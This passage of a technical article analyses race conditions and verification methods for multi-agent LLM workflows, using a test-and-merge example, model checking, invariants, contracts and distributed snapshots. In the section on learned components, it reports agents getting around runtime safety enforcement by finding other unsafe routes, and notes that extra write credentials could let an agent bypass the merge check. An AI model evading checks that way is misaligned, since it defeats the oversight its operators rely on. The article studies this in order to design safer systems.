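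| TestRunner event | Candidate and status | Same candidate as proposed? | "Since" without the pending term | "Since" as written | Merge B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | A, pending | no | false | false | no |
| r2 | A, passed | no | true | true | no |
| r3 | B, pending | yes | true | false | no |
| r4 | B, checking | yes | true | false | no |
| r5 | B, passed | yes | true | true | yes |
| r6 | B, checking | yes | true | true | yes |
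| r7 | B, failed | yes | false | false | no |

At r2, only the identity check prevents the Committer from merging B based on A's test result. By r3 the identity check no longer helps, because the TestRunner has moved on to B. The reset to "pending" then keeps A's pass from counting for B. Without the pending term, A's pass would satisfy the "since" formula because no failure followed it, and the Committer would merge B before its tests had finished.

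The rows for r6 and r7 show why the guard uses "since". A guard that required the latest visible status to be "passed" would block the merge at r6 just because the TestRunner had begun extra tests. One that checked only whether B had ever passed would allow the merge at r7, after the failure. Adding "and the status is not failed now" would fix r7 but would allow the merge again as soon as the TestRunner went back to "checking". With "since", a failure blocks the merge until there is a new pass.

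The terms for the Security agent work the same way, with "cleared" in place of "passed" and "critical" in place of "failed".

### How the two properties differ on one run

The guard and the global condition Φ are closely related because the causal past of an event is always a consistent cut, which Cooper and Marzullo call the event's minimum global state. For c2, this cut is (2, 2), with two events from each component. When the Committer evaluates its guard at c2, it uses the states in that one cut and the history that led to it.

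A checker of global states also has to consider (3, 2) and (4, 2), because the TestRunner may have taken further steps that are not visible to the Committer. So if the latest visible status at a merge is "failed", then "possibly Φ" holds. As the original example shows, "possibly Φ" can also hold when the latest visible status is not "failed".

A stronger example is a failure report that arrives during the merge. Definitely Φ holds in that case, so the merge certainly overlapped a failing status, yet the guard was true when the Committer decided.

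A run can also satisfy the global rule but violate the guard. Suppose the Committer merges before the TestRunner's pass has reached it, and no test ever fails. Φ is false in every cut, so the run certainly satisfies the global rule. But the guard was false at the merge, because it requires visible evidence of a pass and the Committer had none. A check of global states would not reveal that the merge turned out fine only by luck.

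### What the choice costs in theory

Theorists usually compare global and local formulas on Mazurkiewicz traces. A trace here is a run represented as a partial order of events, not a log. Each event is labeled with an action from a finite set, and a fixed relation specifies which pairs of actions are independent. Two events with dependent actions are always ordered, while events with independent actions may be concurrent. The standard question is whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning that at least one trace makes it true, because a specification that no trace satisfies contradicts itself.

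Walukiewicz (2005), in *Difficult configurations*, studies LTrL, a global logic whose formulas are true or false in a consistent cut. The formula φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") holds if some later cut satisfies ψ and φ holds in every cut in between, whichever path it lies on. He proves that satisfiability for LTrL is non-elementary, meaning that no tower of exponentials 2^(2^(...^n)) of fixed height bounds the time needed to decide satisfiability for formulas of size n.

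The proof uses traces made of two independent sequences of events. A cut selects a position in each sequence separately, so a short formula about all cuts can compare any position in one sequence with any position in the other. Walukiewicz uses this to write formulas that force the sequences to contain long binary counters. Nesting "until" one level deeper makes the counter exponentially longer, while the formula grows only by a constant factor. With enough levels, the counters can number the memory cells of a computation that uses as much memory as any chosen tower of exponentials.

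A formula of a local logic is true or false at a single event. *Uniform satisfiability problem for local temporal logics over Mazurkiewicz traces* (Gastin and Kuske, 2010) covers every local logic whose operators can be defined in monadic second-order logic, which can quantify over events and sets of events. The complexity of satisfiability depends on whether the actions and their independence relation, which represent the system's architecture, are fixed in advance or are part of the input.

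| Logic | Input | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| LTrL | Formula | Non-elementary |
| LTrL with "in some later cut" in place of "until" | Formula | At least as hard as any problem solvable in exponential memory |
| Any one local logic with operators definable in monadic second-order logic | Formula, for a fixed architecture | Polynomial memory (PSPACE) |
| Local logics in the literature up to 2010 | Formula and architecture | PSPACE |
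| Local logics whose operator definitions need n alternating blocks of set quantifiers | Formula and architecture | n-fold exponential memory, and some of these logics need that much |

The PSPACE results in the table come from two earlier papers by Gastin and Kuske, and the last row is the new result from 2010. So local formulas require less computation with the operators people normally use, though a designer can define local operators that raise the complexity again.

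A component may be unable to evaluate a formula that is "local" in the sense of these theorems. For example, one of Gastin and Kuske's operators is true if some event concurrent with the present one meets a condition, and a component has no information about such events. The theorems also do not directly cover PT-DTL or CPL, because CPL's models contain messages and variables with arbitrary values, whereas traces use a finite set of actions.

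Satisfiability concerns all possible runs, whereas a monitor checks whether a formula is true in one run. A non-elementary bound for LTrL therefore doesn't mean that checking a global condition on a recorded run is impractical, and the PSPACE results don't explain why Bollig's guard takes a fraction of a millisecond. The theory is more relevant to tools that look for contradictions in a specification or check a design against it, and Walukiewicz notes that his results also bound the complexity of checking designs.

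Adsul, Gastin and colleagues (2024) show in *An expressively complete local past propositional dynamic logic over Mazurkiewicz traces* that a local logic about the past can express every regular property of traces, meaning every property that finite automata spread over the components can recognise. So restricting formulas to the past need not reduce what they can express about a completed trace. But Walukiewicz concludes from his lower bounds that PSPACE local logics require large formulas to express global properties, if they can express them at all. A global formula may well be easier for a person to write and review.

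### Common specification errors

The easiest mistake to make in CPL is to put "since" on the wrong component's history. Suppose the TestRunner goes from "passed" to "failed" to "checking", and its report of the failure gets delayed. The Committer receives the pass and then the news that checking has resumed. The formula

@TestRunner(status ≠ failed) S @TestRunner(status = passed)

applies "since" to the Committer's events. At none of them was a failure the latest visible status, so the formula is true and the Committer merges. With "since" inside the brackets, as in @TestRunner(status ≠ failed S status = passed), the formula follows the TestRunner's own history. That history includes the failure, so the formula is false.

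Bollig saw this mistake when he asked the coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, to write workflows from short prose descriptions. In one task, a component recorded three status updates before any information about them passed down a chain to the component that had to decide. In one of three runs, the agent put "since" outside the brackets, then found and fixed the error using tests it had written. If each update is a pass, a failure or further checking, there are 27 possible histories. The misplaced "since" gives the wrong answer on only the four in which a pass is followed only by checking, so a handful of tests could easily miss the error. The final versions from all three runs were correct on all 27 histories, but the task did not involve different candidates, so it did not test whether the agent would include the identity check.

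Results for PDDL, a language for describing planning tasks, are less encouraging. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL had the right meaning. PDDL is not a temporal logic, and the survey gives most of its main claims the lowest certainty rating. Still, a formula that a tool accepts may easily mean something other than what its author intended, and running it on small hand-made histories like the one from r1 to r7 is an easy way to find out.

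It is just as easy to leave out the version when writing about global states. As it stands, Φ would count a failure of version A against a merge of version B. The corrected condition also requires the TestRunner's candidate to equal the Committer's. The candidate's identifier must change whenever the code changes, as a hash of the code would. Using the pull request number would let an old pass justify merging new code, because the number stays the same when someone adds a commit.

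Finally, a guard may require something that no component can observe. "Merge only if the status is 'passed' at this moment" is a sensible requirement on global states, but the Committer cannot evaluate it because its latest information about the TestRunner may always be out of date. If the TestRunner had to wait for the Committer's acknowledgement before changing its status, the formula would always hold, but only because the TestRunner would record the fault after the merge instead of before it. The broken code would still be merged.

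A component would do better to wait for a fact that cannot go out of date. The TestRunner could finish all its tests, including the additional ones, and then set a "final pass" status that it never changes for that candidate. Once the Committer has seen that status, it can rely on the status still holding. This would slow merging, since Bollig's guard allows a merge as soon as the required tests pass. A token could serve the same purpose for the robots at the gateway. If only the robot holding the token may enter, and it passes the token on only after leaving, each robot needs to check just its own state.

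## Proving the design before it runs

If the Committer waits for a final pass result that the TestRunner never changes, the race between the merge and the failure should disappear. A proof must cover every run the design allows, including orders of events that nobody has observed. One approach is to model the whole system and show that no reachable state breaks the requirement. Another is to prove a property of each component separately and combine the results.

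### A model that includes messages in transit

An interleaving model consists of the system's possible states and the steps between them. Components take steps one at a time, and any component that can act may go next. The model therefore contains both orders of any two concurrent events.

The race exists only because a report takes time to arrive, so the state has to include the messages in transit. If a modeller leaves them out and lets the Committer read the TestRunner's status directly, the Committer in that model never merges a patch that has already failed, and the race seems impossible.

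Three values are enough to describe a state of the original protocol: how many of its four events the TestRunner has completed, how many reports the Committer has received, and whether the Committer has merged. The reports in transit are those sent but not yet received. If reports arrive in the order sent and the Committer can merge only while its latest report is a pass, the system can reach 13 states.

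| TestRunner's last event | TestRunner's status | Reachable states | States with merged ∧ failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | not set | 1 | 0 |
| t1, sets status to passed | passed | 1 | 0 |
| t2, sends the pass | passed | 3 | 0 |
| t3, sets status to failed | failed | 3 | 1 |
| t4, sends the failure | failed | 5 | 2 |

So "merged implies not failed" does not hold in every reachable state, which means it is not an invariant. The shortest routes to a bad state have five steps. In the order t1, t2, c1, c2, t3, the merge is proper and the fault turns up afterwards. In the order t1, t2, c1, t3, c2, the Committer merges a patch that has already failed. Both routes end in the same state, so merged ∧ failed was too broad a condition for judging a single run. For a design, it is reasonable to rule that state out, since the owner of the main branch wants neither outcome.

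A model checker automates this search. It starts from the initial state, applies every possible step, stores each new state and stops when no new ones appear. Storing states takes far less work than listing orders of events. Four components with ten independent events each can interleave in about 4.7 × 10²¹ ways, but they have only 11⁴ = 14,641 combined states. The number of states still grows quickly with the number of components, reaching about 26 billion for ten.

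Khan's work on agents with shared memory illustrates the practical limits of exhaustive checking. He used TLC, a model checker for the specification language TLA+. The largest search it completed covered two agents, one memory cell and three operations, and found 9,348,770 states in 38 seconds. With three agents and six operations, TLC passed 150 million states in ten minutes without finishing. It had found no violation, but there could still be one in the states it had not reached.

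Sometimes checking a small model is enough to verify systems of any size. In *A Case Study on Parametric Verification of Failure Detectors*, Tran, Konnov and Widder (2021) studied an algorithm that components use to detect each other's crashes. Their model of N components has N² message buffers, one for each pair of sender and receiver, and lets components crash. They proved that for a class of algorithms in which all components run the same program and treat each other alike, a property that holds for two components holds for every N. The merge protocol is outside this class because the TestRunner and the Committer run different programs.

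### An invariant that survives every step

An inductive invariant lets one prove a property without listing the states at all. It is a condition I that meets three requirements:

- I holds in the initial state.
- If I holds before a step, it holds after the step.
- I implies the property to be proved.

In the revised protocol, the TestRunner's status starts as "testing" and changes once, to either "failed" or "final" (a permanent pass). The Committer merges only after receiving a report of a final pass.

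The property to prove is merged → status ≠ failed, and it is not inductive as it stands. Imagine a state in which the Committer has merged while the status is still "testing". The property holds there, but a single step, in which a test finds a fault, breaks it. The revised protocol never reaches such a state, but the proof has to rule it out explicitly. This stronger condition does so:

J = (in_transit ∨ received ∨ merged) → status = final

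Here ∨ means "or", in_transit is true while a final pass is on its way, and received is true once the Committer has one. All three variables start out false, so J holds initially. Five kinds of protocol steps matter, excluding failure reports, which never enable a merge.

| Step | Possible when | Effect | Why J still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test finds a fault | status = testing | status becomes failed | By J, all three variables on the left are false |
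| The last test passes | status = testing | status becomes final | The right-hand side of J is now true |
| TestRunner sends the final pass | status = final | in_transit becomes true | The status is final |
| Committer receives it | in_transit | received becomes true, in_transit false | By J, the status was already final |
| Committer merges | received | merged becomes true | By J, the status was already final |

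J also implies the property, because a final status is not a failed one. The proof holds however long messages take and whatever order the components act in. If the patch has several versions, each needs its own copy of the four variables.

The original protocol allows a step from "passed" to "failed" while the pass is in transit or after the Committer has received it, and no condition like J remains true after that step.

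Finding the right condition is usually the hard part, and model checking small cases can help. Tran and colleagues wanted to prove that their algorithm never reports a working component as crashed, whatever the limits on message delay and on the components' relative speeds. They first checked models with fixed limits, which helped them find inductive invariants, and then proved the general case with Ivy, an interactive theorem prover.

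Enforcing J delays merges. If the required tests take 5 minutes and the additional ones 40, a good patch can enter the main branch after about 45 minutes instead of 5. Some kinds of testing, such as trying random inputs, have no natural end, and a Committer waiting for them would never merge. J would still hold, since a system that never merges satisfies it trivially. The team can shorten the wait by moving some tests out of the set that counts towards the final pass. The proof would still be valid, but it would not cover faults that only those tests can find.

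### Contracts for one component at a time

The table above depends on what each component guarantees. The TestRunner sends a final pass only when every test has passed, and it never changes that status. The Committer merges only after receiving a final pass. If a team writes each guarantee as a contract, it can replace the Committer with another program and check only that program against the Committer's contract.

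In its simplest form, the rule for combining contracts has two premises. The TestRunner guarantees A, that every final pass is true and permanent. If A holds, the Committer guarantees P, that it never merges a failing patch. The two together therefore guarantee P, and nobody has to explore their combined states to prove it.

Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, illustrate this assume–guarantee reasoning with a program that computes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b. One process subtracts b from a whenever a is larger, and the other subtracts a from b whenever b is larger. In a more detailed version, the first process copies b into a private variable and subtracts the copy from a in a later step. This process could be wrong by itself, because b might change between the two steps. It is correct if b never changes while a is larger than b, which the other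 process guarantees. An agent that calls a model between reading and writing shared data leaves the same gap.

Contracts often depend on each other. Suppose the TestRunner saves time by testing only the parts of the program that a patch changes. Its final passes are then reliable only if the main branch was already sound, and the Committer keeps the main branch sound only if those passes are reliable. Despite the apparent circularity, both guarantees hold if the main branch is sound at the start, because neither failure can happen first. An unreliable pass requires a main branch that is already unsound, and a bad merge requires an earlier unreliable pass.

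This reasoning requires safety properties, which a run can break only at an identifiable point. Abadi and Lamport illustrate why with two processes that copy each other's output. One repeatedly sets c to the value of d, the other sets d to the value of c, and both variables start at 0. If d is always 0, then c is always 0, and vice versa, and the reasoning correctly concludes that both stay at 0. If d eventually equals 1, then c does too, and vice versa, but it would be wrong to conclude that either variable ever reaches 1. Two agents that each promise to reply once the other has written have the same problem, since both can keep their promises by staying silent.

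The contract also needs a precise form. The obvious choice is E → M, where E is the assumption and M the guarantee. But as Abadi and Lamport point out, this allows a component to break its guarantee first if its surroundings break the assumption later. Two components could then both misbehave, each excused by the other. The stronger form, written here as E ⊳ M, requires M to remain true at least one step longer than E. Misra and Chandy proposed the idea in 1981. For two safety properties it gives this rule:

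```
M₁ ⊳ M₂        M₂ ⊳ M₁
----------------------
       M₁ ∧ M₂
```

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. Both guarantees have to hold in the initial state. If both have held up to some step, each component's assumption has held up to that step, so both guarantees must also hold at the next step.

Circular rules still need care. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) describe circularity as a known source of unsound rules, which can "prove" false statements. They also show that several rules are incomplete, meaning that those rules alone cannot prove every true property. Failing to find suitable contracts therefore does not show that a design is faulty.

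### Local programs from one global workflow

With contracts, developers still have to write separate programs that fit together. In a choreography, they instead write one program for the whole system, and a tool derives each component's local program from it, a step called projection. ZipperGen, the framework in which Bollig evaluates his merge guard, does this for language-model agents.

*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) defines the projection statement by statement. A message becomes a send in the sender's program and a receive in the receiver's. An action, such as a model call, a tool call or a human decision, appears only in the program of the component that performs it. For a branch or loop, the projection adds the control messages described earlier. One goes to every other component that takes part in any of the alternatives,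 and each recipient branches on the value it receives.

An example shows why ZipperGen's control messages are necessary. A Planner writes a plan and decides whether a human Reviewer should comment on it. An Executor carries out the plan, and an Orchestrator combines the result with the comments. Review and execution can run at the same time, so the result may arrive first. If the Orchestrator handled messages in the order they arrived, it could take the result too early and have no valid way to continue. With ZipperGen, the Planner sends the Orchestrator a message that a review is under way, so the Orchestrator takes the comments first.

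Bollig and colleagues prove that, apart from control messages, the local programs together have exactly the same complete runs as the global workflow. They also prove deadlock freedom, which they define to mean that every partial run can be extended to a complete one. The proof assistant Lean has checked the results. For n components and a workflow with |P| statements, the total size of the local programs is at most n|P| + 2(n−1)|P|, so 4 components and 50 statements give at most 500.

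The guarantee covers any well-typed workflow, including one that a language model writes while the system is running. This seems to be a good division of labour, because the model has to produce one syntactically valid program and does not have to match sends and receives across several.

But freedom from deadlock does not prevent the merge race. Here is the original protocol as a workflow:

```
1  act TestRunner : status = required_tests(patch)
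2  msg TestRunner(status) -> Committer(report)
3  act TestRunner : status = further_tests(patch)
4  act Committer : merged = merge_if_passed(report)
5  msg TestRunner(status) -> Committer(report)
```

The merge in line 4 can happen before the further tests in line 3, because the order of lines only constrains events of the same component, and no message connects these two lines. The projected programs would run without deadlock but could still merge a failing patch. Swapping lines 4 and 5 fixes this. The Committer then waits for the second report before merging, so the merge happens after the further tests in every run.

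Even the corrected workflow depends on merge_if_passed doing what its name suggests, since ZipperGen treats actions as black boxes. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that developers who use ZipperGen still need task-level checks and assumptions about whether actions terminate and how they are scheduled. For example, a model call that never returns can stop a deadlock-free workflow, because deadlock freedom only requires that a way to finish exists.

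### Agents that share memory

Many agent systems coordinate through shared memory, where a value may change during a model call. Khan defines the resulting fault, stale generation, for a history, meaning the log of all completed operations, each with the read, generation and write phases described earlier. It occurs if there are operations i and j by different agents, and a memory cell c that i reads and j writes, such that

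read_time(i) < write_time(j) < write_time(i)

and the value that i read from c differs from the value that j wrote.

Suppose a shared cell holds the test status. The TestRunner writes "passed" at time 1, the Committer reads it at time 2, the TestRunner writes "failed" at time 3, and the Committer commits the merge at time 4. This is stale generation because the status changed between the Committer's read and its commit.

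Giving each agent a consistent snapshot of the memory does not prevent stale generation. A snapshot guarantees that every value is the latest when it is read, and "passed" was the latest value at time 2. TLC found a history of this kind with two agents and one cell. The Committer needs the values it has read to stay valid until it commits. Khan proves that in any history without stale generation, other agents either did not change the cells an operation had read between its reads and its commit, or their changes left the same values in place.

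Two standard methods achieve this. With locking, an agent reserves the cells before reading them, and other agents cannot use them until it has finished. With a commit check, agents work without reserving cells, but the software rejects an operation at the end if any value it read has changed. Databases use the second method under the name serializable snapshot isolation. In the merge example, the check would reject the merge at time 4. The TestRunner could still find a fault after a merge, so "merged implies not failed" would still need the final pass. Rejecting an operation also does not undo its effects outside the store, such as code the agent has already pushed to a repository.

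Khan formalises three more anomalies and builds a countermeasure for each.

| Anomaly | What goes wrong | Countermeasure | Occurrences without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal cascade | An operation stands although the software cancelled another one whose output it had used | Cancel dependent operations too | 120 and 0 of 120 sessions with a cancelled plan |
| Tool-effect reordering | Effects on the outside world happen in a different order from the one the agent requested | Run the calls in the requested order | 24 and 0 of 33 turns with several calls |
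| Phantom tool | An agent calls a tool that has changed or disappeared since it planned the call | Check the tool again, or keep the planned version | 1,000 and 0 of 1,000 scripted runs |

The zeros are unsurprising, since each countermeasure excludes its anomaly by construction. They mainly confirm that the programs do what the proofs say.

TLC found an example of each anomaly with at most two agents, two cells and four operations. Each example remains valid in a larger system, because the extra agents can do nothing. However, finding no example in a small system does not rule one out in a larger system.

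To get general guarantees, Khan used Verus, a tool for proving properties of Rust programs. He proved that his detector for stale generation reports exactly the cases that fit the definition, and that both locking and the full commit check prevent them. The development has 274 separately checked statements. It relies on Verus and its standard library being correct, on two axioms about how the program's text values correspond to values in the model, and on three unproved statements about the lock that makes operations take turns. The statements about the lock matter most here because the proofs describe one operation at a time and depend on the lock to extend them to programs running in parallel.

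### How often it happens and what prevention costs

Khan measured stale generation in GPT-4o, running 100 sessions for each combination of workload and protection. The commit check in this test skipped read-only operations.

| Workload | How the agents interact | No protection | Locking | Partial commit check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit-review | Both agents read the document before either writes | 100% | 0% | 0% |
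| Plan-execute | The second agent starts after the first has finished | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Triage | Three agents with overlapping reads and writes | 33% | 0% | 3% |

One of the first two workloads was designed to make stale generation unavoidable and the other to suppress it, so only the triage figure is informative, and it describes a single three-agent pipeline. The remaining 3% came from an agent that read an outdated ticket and passed on its conclusion without writing to the store. The partial check never examined that operation, but the full check does, and the proof of safety applies to the full check without conditions.

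Two other measurements suggest that the system's design matters most. In six scenarios modelled on published examples for agent frameworks, stale generation appeared in 90 of 100 sessions with a shared workspace and in none of 500 without one. Khan also searched the public part of Cemri and colleagues' collection of agent runs. He could convert 600 of its 1,242 runs into the required format and found no stale generation in them, because few used memory in a way that would allow it. Khan says that the rate in production systems is unknown.

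A simpler fault, the lost update, is easy to reproduce in real software. Four agents on Letta, a platform that lets agents share blocks of memory, each tried to add one step to a common plan in each of six rounds. Later writes silently erased 18 of the 24 additions.

Prevention uses extra tokens because an agent must regenerate any work that is rejected. In the triage workload, locking raised the cost per session by 62% with GPT-4o and by 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, with little or no increase in the other two workloads. Any effect of the commit check could not be distinguished from normal variation between sessions. A more sensitive comparison found that it used 8% more tokens on plan-execute, but the software rejected 5% of commits at random in those runs, which accounts for part of the increase.

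The most useful result comes from 155 paired sessions with GPT-4o-mini in which Khan varied how often agents interfered with each other. The percentage increase in token use was about 1.08 times the percentage of commits rejected, so if the check rejects one commit in five, the agents use about 22% more tokens. A team can measure its own rejection rate and use it to estimate the increase.

### Whether the model's randomness matters

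Khan assumes that a language model always gives the same output for the same input, but deployed models usually do not. The proofs do not depend on this assumption, because they allow an operation to write any value. The assumption is needed to conclude that an outdated value changed what an agent did, and not just that the agent used it.

Khan tested that step by giving agents the same context twice and changing only the value in question. In a controlled task with fixed answer categories, the decision changed in 150 of 200 cases. In the recorded sessions, the result depended on the agent's role. A reviewer assessing the document changed its verdict in all 43 cases, while an engineer changed its decision in 18 of 33 and an editor writing independently of the old text did so in none of 100. In the edit-review workload, the changed value therefore affected the decision in only 43 of 143 cases.

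These figures need a baseline, because a model that samples its answers can give different decisions on an identical prompt. Khan treats the chance of disagreement as zero when the old and new values are equal. To isolate the effect of the value, one would subtract the rate at which decisions change when the prompt stays the same. The editor's 0 of 100 suggests that this rate can be very low for some tasks, but that result covers only one role in one workload. The effect for the reviewer is large enough that random variation alone is unlikely to explain it.

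A designer can avoid the issue by treating each model call as a step that may return anything. J still holds as long as ordinary software checks for the final pass before it merges. If the model decides when to merge, the last row of the table no longer has the condition "received", and J fails.

### Contracts for learned components

A contract for a component that contains a language model can rest on a proof about the model, on software that enforces the contract, or on an assumption. Such a proof is not yet feasible. According to Dantas and colleagues, no existing system gives formally grounded safety guarantees for language-model agents' plans at the level of whole tasks.

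An assumption may hold for one model and fail for another, as the tool-effect reordering in Khan's study shows. If a model requests several tool calls in one turn, LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, runs them at the same time. This is safe if the model requests dependent calls in separate turns. Khan gave models a task with five steps, from creating a database to sending live traffic to it, and simulated the tools and their delays. GPT-4o-mini requested several calls at once in all 30 turns, and in 22 of them the effects happened out of order. In some runs, live traffic went to a database that did not exist yet. Claude Haiku 4.5 always requested one call per turn and never had the problem.

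A team that tested only with Claude Haiku 4.5 would have seen its assumption hold, and a later change of model would have broken it without any error message. The team could not have found the problem in the conversation log, which listed the results in the requested order even when the effects had happened in a different order. Software that ran the calls one at a time removed the problem for every model tested. The delays were simulated, so 22 in 30 does not predict the rate in practice, but the case for enforcing the order does not depend on the exact rate.

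An agent may get around enforcement. Dantas and colleagues cite a study of household agents in which monitoring during the run reduced unsafe actions by 65.37%. In another study, of agents that carry out transactions with tools, the software blocked 94% of unsafe actions. But the agents found other unsafe routes, so in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The second result comes from a single study.

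For the merge protocol, this means that the Committer must be able to change the main branch only through the software that checks for a final pass. If the agent also has a command line with write access to the repository, the model needs another step that can set merged to true at any time. That step does not preserve J, so the proof depends on the agent's credentials as well as its messages.

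## Checking a run with consistent global snapshots

A proof covers a model of the system, and the deployed system may differ from that model, for example because someone gave the Committer a second way to write to the main branch. Checking actual runs can reveal such differences. One way to check a run is to read every component's state and evaluate the requirement on those states together. The states must form a consistent cut, and states read at different moments may not. *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) introduced a way to collect states that always form a consistent cut.

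### The marker algorithm

The algorithm runs alongside the system without pausing it. Each component records its own state, and the receiver at the end of each channel records the messages in transit. To coordinate this, components send each other markers, which are special messages with no effect on the system's own work. They follow two rules:

- **Sending.** After recording its state, a component sends one marker on each outgoing channel before it sends anything else there.
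- **Receiving.** When a marker arrives on a channel, a component that has not yet recorded its state does so at once and records that channel as empty. A component that has already recorded its state records the channel as the messages that arrived on it after that recording and before the marker.

Any component can start a snapshot by recording its state unprompted, and several may start independently. A component finishes once it has received a marker on every incoming channel. It then sends its records to whoever evaluates the snapshot.

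In the merge example, the only channel leads from the TestRunner to the Committer, so the TestRunner has to start the snapshot. If the Committer started it alone, it would have no channel to send its marker on, and the TestRunner would never record its state. In general, every component must either start the snapshot or be reachable through a chain of channels from one that does.

Suppose the two clocks in the example agree, so their readings can be compared. The TestRunner records its state at 9.10, just after sending the pass, and then sends a marker. The snapshot depends on when the Committer records its own state.

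| When the Committer records its state | Committer's recorded state | Recorded channel | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 9.20, unprompted; the marker arrives at 9.60 | Nothing received | The pass | (2, 0) |
| At 9.60, when the marker arrives | Holds the pass | Empty | (2, 1) |
| At 10.60, when the marker arrives | Has decided to merge | Empty | (2, 2) |

All three cuts are consistent, because the marker separates the messages that the TestRunner sent before recording its state from those it sent afterwards.

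Chandy and Lamport use a system that passes a single token back and forth to show why the channels matter. The patrol robots could pass such a token to control entry to their gateway. Suppose a monitor records robot R1 while it holds the token, then records the channel after R1 has sent the token. The snapshot contains two tokens, as if two robots could enter at once. If the monitor instead records the channel before R1 sends the token and records R1 afterward, the snapshot contains no token. The marker rules prevent both errors by ensuring that the sender's recorded state and the recorded channel reflect the same set of sent messages.

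The algorithm assumes that no component fails and that channels deliver every message unaltered, in the order sent, after a finite delay. Without ordered delivery, the failure report could overtake the marker. The Committer would then record its state after c3, and the cut (2, 3) would contain the receipt of a report that the TestRunner had not yet sent. If the marker overtook the pass, the pass would be missing from the recorded states of both the Committer and the channel. Numbering the messages solves this problem by letting the receiver put them back in order. A crash is harder to handle because the snapshot cannot finish until the missing marker arrives.

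With agents, ordinary software around the model should handle the markers, since a marker in the prompt could change the model's behaviour. The markers must also cover every channel, including shared files. For example, if the TestRunner writes a failure to a results file after recording its state, and the Committer reads the file before receiving the marker, the snapshot will include the read but not the write.

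### A recorded state that never occurred

The last snapshot in the table shows a merged patch whose status is "passed". If the clocks agree, the system was never in that state. After the pass arrived, the system went through the cuts (3, 1), (4, 1) and (4, 2), and the status had been "failed" for 0.3 seconds when the Committer decided.

Chandy and Lamport prove that the system could have reached the recorded state from the state in which the snapshot algorithm started, and could then have gone on to the state in which the algorithm finished.

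The proof reorders the events. An event is "early" if it happened before its component recorded its state, and "late" if it happened afterward. From the start at 9.10 to the end at 10.60, the events were c1 (early), t3 (late), t4 (late) and c2 (early). When a late event comes immediately before an early one, the two can swap places because they belong to different components and the late event cannot send a message that the early one receives. The marker would have arrived before that message and made the receiver record its state first.

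Moving c2 ahead of t4 and then t3 gives the order c1, c2, t3, t4, which puts all the early events first. The state after the early events is (2, 2), as recorded. The snapshot therefore lies on a path through the lattice from the starting cut (2, 0) to the finishing cut (4, 2), though the run may have taken a different path.

### What one snapshot can settle

This guarantee is enough for a stable property, which stays true once it becomes true. Chandy and Lamport's examples include a computation that has ended, a deadlock and the loss of every token in a ring. If the robots lose their gateway token, no robot can ever enter again.

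If a stable property is true in the snapshot, it is true when the algorithm finishes, because the system could have reached its state at that point from the recorded state. If the property is false in the snapshot, it was false when the algorithm started, because otherwise it would have stayed true. It may have become true while the snapshot was in progress, in which case a later snapshot would find it.

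Some properties are stable only until someone intervenes. Chandy and Lamport point out that an operator can break a deadlock, and they suggest asking whether a particular numbered phase of the computation has ended. Similarly, reverting a merge can make "the main branch contains a failing patch" false, but "someone merged candidate B, and B has failed a test" stays true.

The race between the merge and the failure is not stable. The dangerous state is the one just before a bad merge, when the test has failed but the Committer is still relying on the pass:

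Ψ = (status = failed) ∧ (the Committer holds the pass and has not decided)

An order of events passes through Ψ if and only if the failure comes before the merge decision, so this condition needs no extra event to mark the end of the merge. In the run above, Ψ was true from 10.00 to 10.30, but none of the three snapshots in the table captured this. Taking snapshots more often would make detection more likely but could not guarantee it.

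A component can make a fact about itself permanent by logging it, but neither component can observe Ψ, so neither can log it. Instead, each component can include its whole event log, with vector clocks, in its recorded state. Events never leave the logs, so once the logs allow an order of events that passes through Ψ, they always will, which makes this a stable property. The snapshot collects mutually consistent logs, and a checker must still search them for such an order.

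### Searching every consistent cut

The TestRunner can have completed 0 to 4 events and the Committer 0 to 3, which makes 20 combinations. Only 12 are consistent, because the Committer cannot receive the pass before t2 or the failure report before t4.

| Committer events | Possible numbers of TestRunner events | Consistent cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 |
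| 3 | 4 | 1 |

Ψ is true in two of these cuts, (3, 1) and (4, 1), so "possibly Ψ" holds. If c2 comes before t3, the run avoids both cuts, so "definitely Ψ" does not hold and the verdict is unknown.

In a larger run, a program can search the lattice level by level, as Cooper and Marzullo proposed. Level k contains every consistent cut with k events, and the program builds the next level by adding one event to each cut in every way that keeps it consistent. To check "possibly", the program stops at the first cut in which Ψ is true. To check "definitely", it drops every cut in which Ψ is true and continues from the others. If no cuts remain at some level, every order of events must have passed through a cut in which Ψ is true.

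| Level | Consistent cuts | Cuts reachable without passing through Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (3, 0), (2, 1) | (3, 0), (2, 1) |
| 4 | (4, 0), (3, 1), (2, 2) | (4, 0), (2, 2) |
| 5 | (4, 1), (3, 2) | (3, 2) |
| 6 | (4, 2) | (4, 2) |

A monitor that searches during the run can conclude "definitely" too early. Suppose it has received only t1, t2, t3 and c1. Every order of these four events ends at (3, 1), so Ψ looks unavoidable. When the report of c2 arrives, it opens a route through (2, 2). The monitor must wait until it has all the cuts of a level before concluding "definitely", but it can safely report "possibly" immediately.

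The number of cuts is the main obstacle. Two components with 100 events each and no messages have 10,201 consistent cuts, while ten such components have 101¹⁰, or about 1.1 × 10²⁰. Checking them all at a billion cuts per second would take about 3,500 years. Communication reduces this number. If all ten components waited for one another after every ten events, about 10 × 11¹⁰ cuts would remain, not counting the events needed for the waiting, and checking them would take a little over four minutes. Clocks that agree to within a known bound rule out further cuts.

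### Why no shortcut works for every condition

Chase and Garg proved in *On Techniques and their Limitations for the Global Predicate Detection Problem* (1995) that deciding whether some consistent cut satisfies an arbitrary condition is NP-complete. A cleverer search is therefore unlikely to avoid this growth for every condition.

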